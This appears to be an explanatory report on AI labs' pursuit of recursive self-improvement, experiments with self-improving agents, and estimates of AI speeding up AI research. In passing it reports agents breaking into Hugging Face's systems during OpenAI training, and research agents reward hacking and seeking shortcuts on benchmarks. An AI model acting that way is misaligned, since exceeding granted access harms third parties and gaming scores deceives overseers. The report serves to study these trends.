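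OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its April 2018 charter, it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and stated that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It said it would try to build AGI itself, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so.

This definition differs in two ways from the usual idea of a general intelligence. It is based on work that people pay for, so an AI could meet it without being able to do everything a mind can do. The word "systems" could also cover a collection of specialised programs that together could do most jobs. A unified general intelligence would meet the definition, but Drexler's services might too.

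The charter does not list RSI as a goal, but AI research is economically valuable work, so an AGI as OpenAI defines it could probably do much of it. OpenAI was already worried about a race, and it also promised in the charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

### OpenAI makes RSI a goal

In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that scientists were telling him AI had made them two or three times as productive. He argued that AI would improve much faster if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (Fortune, 2025), but acknowledged that it was not the same as an AI updating its own code with no human involved.

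OpenAI soon had deadlines for building AI researchers. In October 2025 Altman predicted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028 (eWeek, *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first deadline. The company defines a "research intern" as AI that can complete clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it, even some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The more capable researcher is also meant to work under human supervision. The journalist Jeremy Kahn describes it in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input.

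A supervised researcher of this kind would be RSI in the broad sense but not autonomous RSI. OpenAI also writes about "full RSI", but says it doesn't yet know how to achieve it safely.

OpenAI has a recursive self-improvement (RSI) team. The job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, describes the team's work as building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research". New members would turn real research tasks, and the models' failures at them, into training data. They would also design tests of research judgment and build economic models of RSI's effects. The pay is $295,000 to $445,000 a year, plus shares.

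The plainest statement of the goal comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on the same day as the company's report. He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Pachocki thinks its researchers could make the models better at mathematics if they concentrated on it, but they prioritize RSI and automated research on alignment because these seem more urgent.

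He adds that he does not think researchers should collectively choose to greatly accelerate AI research, especially in the short term. Similarly, OpenAI lists reasons to automate research, such as solving alignment and building defences against dangerous AI, but says they do not mean that "rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It thinks that decision should depend on whether people can keep control and on informed democratic choices.

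These statements are only just compatible. OpenAI can work towards an automated researcher and still hope to limit how fast it is used, but a company that builds a very capable researcher to stay ahead will have a strong reason to use it. Kahn finds part of Pachocki's argument circular, because Pachocki offers defence against powerful AI as the best reason to build more powerful AI quickly, yet also hopes that companies will slow down.

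In *Research acceleration*, a blog post about the two publications, the programmer Willison (2026) thought that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI". AGI is still part of the company's plans, though. Pachocki lists giving everyone a "personal AGI" as one of three priorities, but he considers the automated researcher far more urgent.

### Anthropic, xAI and the others

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, writes about RSI as something that may happen and that people should prepare for. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a trend towards AI that can design its own successor, calls this outcome "not inevitable" and warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. It sets out three possible futures:

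- Progress stalls, perhaps because good research judgment can't come from more computing power and data, or because there isn't enough electricity or hardware.
- AI does most of the work of developing AI, but people still choose the direction and judge the results.
- AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly check what they do.

Anthropic thought it was probably heading for the second of these futures. Unlike OpenAI with its automated researcher, it did not announce autonomous RSI as a target or set a date for it. It also expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

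Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in wording than in practice. Anthropic opens the essay by saying that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. The company is therefore helping to create the trend it wants everyone to prepare for. The wording still matters because the public can hold OpenAI to a deadline of March 2028, while Anthropic has given no comparable date.

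In March 2026, Musk said of the Grok models made by his company xAI that "humans are gradually getting less and less in the loop", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The reporters contrasted his remark with OpenAI's caution. But Musk was describing how xAI works, and a remark like this is much less informative than a published plan.

Hassabis, who now runs Google DeepMind, uses the Singularitarians' term "singularity" but does not set RSI as a target. In a conversation reported by Stanford GSB (2026) in June, he guessed that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He expects AGI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. He also worries that competition will push the leading laboratories into a race to the bottom, and wants governments to regulate AI quickly enough to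 prevent it.

Some start-ups have made self-improvement their whole purpose. One of them, Recursive, wants to achieve autonomous RSI by building a model that finds its own weaknesses and redesigns itself to fix them without human involvement. In an interview, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, one of its founders said that no one had yet achieved this. The company's method is "open-endedness", in which a system keeps finding new problems and new kinds of solution instead of working towards a fixed target. In Japan, the research company Sakana AI opened an RSI Lab in the summer of 2026.

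Academic researchers have also taken up the subject. The 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, included a workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement. By then, researchers could present work on the subject there without being Singularitarians or expecting an intelligence explosion.

### Conviction, competition or results?

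The people who run these companies give several reasons for their aims, but they are describing their own motives, often years later, so the dates are more reliable evidence.

DeepMind and OpenAI both committed to general intelligence before they had much reason to think it would be profitable. In 2010 few investors were interested in it. In a critical history for the AI Now Institute, the journalist Brian Merchant points out that OpenAI had no business model until it released the image generator DALL-E and then ChatGPT. Its leaders believed that AGI itself would solve this problem and bring profits. Merchant treats this belief as a substitute for a business plan. It may have been, but it is also what one would expect of people who really believed in AGI, since there were easier ways to raise money in 2015.

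Belief in recursive self-improvement (RSI) explains much less about why the companies adopted it as an aim. I. J. Good had published his argument in 1965, and people in the institute's circle had been discussing self-improving AI with future leaders of the field since at least 2010. If belief had been enough, the companies could have made RSI a goal much earlier.

Then their methods started to work. According to OpenAI's *Ten years*, the company had three results in 2017 that it came to regard as foundational: a program that played a one-on-one version of the video game Dota; a language model that had learned something about the meaning of text, including whether it was positive or negative, without labelled examples; and a way to train AI systems from people's preferences. OpenAI concluded that it had to repeat all three with far more computing power. Pachocki says that the company then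 sought much more computing power than it had originally planned and concentrated on a few methods that kept improving as they grew.

He presents RSI as the next step in the same strategy. More computing power used to mean a larger model, while people still had to devise and run the experiments. Once AI agents can do some of that work, a company can also use computing power to get more research done. Pachocki calls automated research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". This is quite different from Yudkowsky's idea of a program that understands its own design. OpenAI shares a goal and a phrase with the early Singularitarians, but it seems to have adopted the goal mainly because of its own experiments.

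Research results can also convince people that these aims are achievable, as they did for Pachocki. In mid-2023 he and a colleague saw the first signs that they could scale up the training of models that reason step by step. He recalls that they spent that night at the office, trying to take in that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes.

Competition mattered from the beginning, since Google's purchase of DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI. It also best explains why companies continue work that their own leaders describe as dangerous. Suppose two companies would both prefer that neither automate its research quickly. If one holds back alone, the other takes the lead, so each has a reason to go on regardless of what the other does. Pachocki describes almost exactly this situation in his essay, where he argues that the industry should be careful about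 accelerating but that OpenAI must work on RSI to keep up. Anthropic likewise argues that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change which company was ahead.

But rivalry doesn't determine everything a company does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, without waiting for its competitors, after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Rivalry also doesn't explain why companies came to compete over RSI in particular. A company will race to automate research only if it thinks the automation will work, and the evidence for that came from better models and coding agents.

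Some of the recent enthusiasm is probably marketing. After Anthropic's essay appeared in June 2026, other companies quickly began using the term, and the analyst Michael Spencer observed that several start-ups with very large first funding rounds were focused on it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, saw in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Marketing can't fully explain OpenAI's interest, because the company had set its targets eight months before the essay and had changed its research priorities to meet them.

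A company can also move towards RSI without believing in an intelligence explosion, because each step is useful in itself. An assistant that fixes bugs saves engineers time whether or not a later version can design its own successor. Anthropic's history of its own work describes a series of changes that would each have made sense to a software company with no interest in the Singularity. From 2021 to 2023 its staff wrote code by hand. Then they began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, later they let agents edit whole files, and now they give agents hours of work at a time.

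## What have systems built to improve themselves done so far?

Companies choose what to disclose about their own work, but researchers have also published the methods and scores from experiments with self-improving systems. The best of these systems have produced agents that match those people spent years refining. It is much harder to show that any of the systems became better at making improvements.

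### Four things that people call self-improvement

Chen and colleagues found that researchers use "self-improvement" for four quite different activities:

1. **Revising an answer.** A model criticises its own draft and writes another. The improvement disappears when the task ends.
2. **Training on self-made data.** A model produces many solutions to a set of problems, keeps the ones that reach the right answer and trains on them. The improvement stays in its weights.
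3. **Rewriting an agent's code.** An agent changes the software around its model, such as its instructions, tools and memory. Developers call this software the harness.
4. **Automating research.** Agents propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results, sometimes about how to train AI.

They also ask how far each loop is closed, meaning how much of the checking people have handed over to the system. Researchers can close the first loop completely by letting a model judge its own revisions, but this works badly. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55% over the ten rounds. A single outside check in the third round restored progress. By 2026, almost every new system of this kind relied on some outside check, such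 as running the code the model had written.

In some training loops, one copy of a model writes problems that are just within reach of another copy, and both learn from the results. This method needs no human examples, but it works well mainly where a program can check the answers.

Some automated research has improved the equipment that AI runs on. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes programs, measures how well they work and builds on the best ones. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, better schedules for Google's data centres and simpler circuits for AI chips. People still chose each problem and decided how to score the solutions.

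Agents that rewrite their own code are the closest to what Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber had in mind, although most of them change only the harness, not the model.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needs a proof before it makes any change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test, because in practice nobody can prove that a new search tool, for example, will help a language model. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It had a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or replacing whole files. In each round:

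1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours those with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the records of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the most promising agents get a further 140. (The stages are shorter on one of the two benchmarks.)
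5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last step makes up for a weakness of testing. Schmidhuber's target theorem takes account of all the rewrites that might follow a change, whereas a test score measures only how good the agent is now, and a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to existing Python software, the best agent's lineage included two agents that scored lower than their parents.

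After 80 rounds on each benchmark, the scores were as follows:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), the 50 tasks used to compare agents | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |

On Polyglot, the first agent did about as well on the 50 tasks as on the full set, so the 50 were not unusually easy. The best agent did worse on the full set, probably because the system had chosen it partly for its luck on those 50. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

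Most of the improvement still seems to be real, because it carried over to conditions that weren't used in the selection. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the first agent using the same model. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

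The new features were the sort a human engineer might add. The agents learned to view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to replace a single piece of text, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent scored about as well as the best open-source agent whose score the benchmark's organisers had checked, but lower than the best private ones.

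The system never changed the weights of its language model, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, or the benchmarks. Zhang, Hu and colleagues would like a later version to retrain its own model, but left this out because of the cost. Even without retraining, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

Another version of the system, in which the first agent made every change, tested whether the agents were getting better at making improvements. It improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the later agents wrote better changes. The evidence is indirect, since it relies on the assumption that an agent that solves more programming tasks is also better at rewriting itself, which is plausible because rewriting itself is a programming task. A version without the archive, which always built on the latest working agent,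 also did worse, because one bad change made all the later ones harder.

In their paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly improved the way it improves itself, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine still depends on benchmarks that people built.

Later systems leave less of their design fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its own score and the success of all its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure that produces their changes.

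### An agent that does AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine used programming tests as a stand-in for the ability to improve AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI measured something closer to that ability. Their system, AIDE², has two loops.

In the inner loop, a research agent gets some existing code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a trained model. It edits the code and checks the public score until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then hands in one solution. The system scores that solution on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden score:

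g(a) = (1/T) × Σ r_t(x_t), summed over the T tasks

Here a is the agent, x_t is the solution it submits for task t, and r_t is that solution's score on the hidden data.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of the research agents so far and rewrites the best one. If the new version gets a higher grade, it becomes the one to rewrite next. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade can't come from a larger budget. The research agent never sees the hidden scores, which makes it harder to cheat.

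In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four rewrites.

The final agent also matched or beat Weco's on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run. One of these was to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The first agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one divided its effort among five strategies and returned to the best solution every five steps with a different strategy. The final agent also read a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full record, which made its typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

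Another accepted change repaired one task's scoring program, which had been crashing on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The repair may account for a little of the rise in the grade, because the final agent could earn points that earlier agents had lost to the crash. It can't explain the gains on the four outside benchmarks.

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means getting a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. They asked agents to speed up small programs for graphics chips, then checked whether the programs were still faster inside a real training run. The hacking rate was 55% for the first agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for Weco's agent. There were only 38 cases, so the difference between the final agent and Weco's was about three cases.

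In the main run, the later rounds improved only the product, not the improver, because Weco's agent wrote all 99 rewrites and did not change. In the earlier equations, m improved while P stayed the same, even though m was itself a research agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the run recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits.

They then tested the improver directly, in what they call an ignition test. They gave the outer-loop job to the best agent from the first half of the run. This agent and Weco's agent, which had produced it, each did three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The discovered agent did about as well, with an average final grade of 0.780 compared with 0.782 for Weco's. It reached its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for Weco's, but with three runs each, that difference could easily be chance. Srikanth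 and colleagues consider the test inconclusive and say that a decisive one would cost too much.

### Questions from unpublished papers

In both experiments, the agents had a score to raise, but researchers often have to decide first what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They used questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not have learned the findings in training or looked them up.

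The first question was whether developers can break down a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The second was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model for analysing tables becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a further budget for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. The grades were 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

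The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly every technical problem without help, including rented machines that kept crashing. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, most of whom had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers found the agents' first ideas sensible and similar to their own. The agents reported failed experiments and did not hide results or invent data to get a better conclusion.

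The problems began after the first ideas failed. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, using small tests with artificial data. It spent the remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for offered no advantage, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap". The agent working on personality had set aside 42 hours to explore but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's page limit.

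AI reviewers' main criticisms of the agents' work were much the same as the human experts'. Over many rounds, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a human researcher might have started again.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up failures. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and software designed for it, and found mostly the same problems. This agent managed its budget badly in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. The researchers could not test Anthropic's Fable 5, because the company had limited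 its abilities in AI research, and stronger models have come out since.

Agents can also choose the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose the questions for five papers and took each paper to a finished draft without research advice from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop standard but below main-conference standard, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had compared these reviewers' ratings with human decisions.

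### What can stand in for human judgement?

Each of these loops needs some signal to take the place of a person who can tell whether the new version is better. Chen and colleagues rank the signals by how far developers can trust them:

1. **Proof checkers** accept only valid proofs, so a system can run for as long as it likes without accepting a false one.
2. **Tests and benchmarks** are reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
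3. **AI judges** can assess almost anything, including an essay, but only as well as their own ability allows. A system that trains against one may learn to please it.
4. **A model's own confidence** costs almost nothing and is the easiest to fool.

In the surveyed papers, systems with stronger signals generally improved more. The weakest signal, a model's own confidence, can even do harm, because a model that rewards itself for high-confidence answers will most strongly reinforce its most confident mistakes.

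The stronger signals also apply to fewer tasks. AIDE² could measure whether a program ran faster, but no such measure exists for whether a research question is interesting. The AI reviewers in the NeurIPS study are a possible substitute, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a good enough reviewer could help train better researchers. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

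Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers judge plans too generously. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which twelve leading models judged 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions that human reviewers had already scored for soundness. The models were consistently too optimistic.

Even with a perfect judge of proposals, a system could pass every test, and detect when a test had stopped being useful, while working on a question that was no longer worth answering. Chen and colleagues think better checking will not solve this, because a check always takes the question as given.

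### How much of AI research can a machine check?

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) thinks this undermines the case for expecting RSI soon. He traces much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training with verifiable rewards, in which developers let a model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever led to correct ones. He accepts that the gains are real and that coding is checkable. But RSI might also require models to choose tasks and notice when an approach has failed, and he sees no reason to assume that these abilities improve along with coding and mathematics, citing the NeurIPS study as his main example.

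Salvaggio also compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they may keep returning to the same ideas and drown out anything new. The comparison fits models that revise their own answers without outside information well. It fits the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² less well, because both had outside tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine also kept an archive of many different lines of agents to build on.

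One reply is that AI companies may not need much open-ended research. Much of their work is making training faster, running models more cheaply and raising scores, all of which a program can measure. Kirgis and colleagues themselves say they don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on the kind of question they tested. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He based this on AI's progress on problems whose answers can be checked.

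The most impressive example of such work in Chen and colleagues' survey is A-Evolve-Training, which took over the later stages of training for a language model with 30 billion parameters and ran for several weeks without human intervention. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, tried them and decided which to keep. Its model came eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal test scores were reaching new highs while its external results were not improving. The system then began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This is close to the judgement that the agents in the NeurIPS study lacked, although people had set A-Evolve-Training's goal and the range of changes it could make.

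A newer benchmark tests this reply more directly because it scores every task. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, gave 13 leading models 45 tasks from AI development, with up to 12 hours on a powerful chip for each. An agent's score, determined by hidden tests, is the share of the gap it closes between a working baseline and the best score possible in theory. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed (74 − 11)/(100 − 11), or about 71%, of the gap.

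The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks about pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that RSI has not arrived. The percentages probably understate the agents' ability, because the theoretical best is sometimes impossible to achieve. For example, a language model can't predict every next word with certainty, so no researcher could bring its loss to zero. A score of 29.7% is also hard to judge without knowing how much of the gap people would close with the same budget.

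The agents' failures are more informative. They stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. The first two problems also appeared in the NeurIPS study. An agent can use a score to see whether an experiment worked, but it still has to decide which experiment to run. So even research with checkable results requires some research taste, the judgement about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Agents need less of it when tests are quick and use little compute, because they can try many bad ideas, but pre-training experiments are slow and use a lot of compute.

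The scores are rising quickly, however. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9% of the gap.

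## How much does AI already speed up AI research inside the companies?

RSI Bench measures what agents can do alone. Inside the companies, people direct the agents and step in when they get stuck, so the same models may contribute much more. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks that year examining Anthropic's records.

Some of these figures measure the amount of code written, others the number of experiments run, and others how fast the models' benchmark scores are rising. An engineer can write eight times as much code without running more experiments if most of the new code is for tools and cleanup. A researcher can run ten times as many experiments and find nothing worth using. Scores can rise faster because a company has hired more people or bought more chips, even if AI has helped very little.

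### Code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the count measures quantity rather than quality.

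The 80% figure can't be converted into a speedup. If Claude wrote only code that an engineer would have written anyway, and took just as long, its share of the code would rise but the work would go no faster.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research the extra code might represent. His simplest model is

U = M^β

Here M is the increase in code, β is the share of time researchers used to spend on coding, and U is the increase in the value of their research. He takes β to be about half, so U is √8, or about 2.8. This estimate could be too low, because the model leaves out any speedup from AI outside coding.

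The estimate could also be too high, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for that reduces an eightfold increase in code to a 4.4-fold one and lowers U to about 2. Because writing code has become so easy or enjoyable, researchers may also write things they don't need, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

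Even if he is right, Anthropic's research as a whole would not go 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

speed-up of research = (increase in labour)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If AI makes each researcher 2.5 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. To double the speed of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive.

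### What the staff think

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, then its best model, than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the claim plausible.

Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explained that, taken literally, this figure would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its staff could work four times as fast, including in meetings.

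People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then. In a February update, METR (2026) wrote that AI was probably speeding developers up more by then, but that its newer data were only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

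A May 2026 survey by METR asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The two can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and those jobs are usually worth less.

Anthropic had already used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence.

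By October, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

### Agents' working hours and experiments

According to OpenAI's measurements, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Kahn described the August figure as more than three days of "research output" for each human day, but it measures running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as much as one that spends eight hours solving the problem, and a researcher can easily raise the total by running four agents at once.

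OpenAI also found that the agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was unclear.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, in data going back to January 2025. Agents probably contributed. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. But OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power also grew significantly over the period, which would allow more experiments even without agents.

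OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for less help. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The number of posts in a main technical support channel also fell. This suggests that agents are removing a source of delay, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

### Tests of research skill

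Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview's result is superhuman performance at a real part of research, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast. Its engineers had presumably already made the code for those models efficient, and in the test the model is given both the goal and a way to measure success.

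In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power and 800 hours of combined work. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also didn't work as well on models the size of those Anthropic sells.

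Anthropic also tried to test research judgement. It searched its researchers' sessions with Claude from early 2026 for moments when the researcher had taken a detour, and found 129. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the step from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, 51% of the time, and the step from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

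Anthropic chose these moments because the human had made a mistake, which biases the comparison in the model's favor. Suppose a researcher and a model each pick a sensible next step 80% of the time, independently of each other. If someone collects only the moments when the researcher chose badly, the model will choose well in 80% of them and look much better than the researcher, even though the two are equally good.

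Anthropic says this too, and uses the human choices only as a fixed standard for comparing models. On that basis, the rise from 51% to 64%, or about 17 more of the 129 moments, is evidence that the models' judgement is improving. The evidence is weaker because the judge was another version of Claude.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which its staff worked on between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people interviewed roughly fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free. METR saw benchmark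 scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on choices METR made in its analysis, such as its assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

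When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

The scores of unreleased models that came after Mythos matter to the case for acceleration because they make it much harder to believe that Mythos was a single jump with no lasting change in pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

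Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) summarized this as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work. The best models also get nearly everything right on Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves little room to show further progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which tested public models, also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

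### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

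The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all the research. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit. Without that contribution, the company would still make 1.2 units a year.

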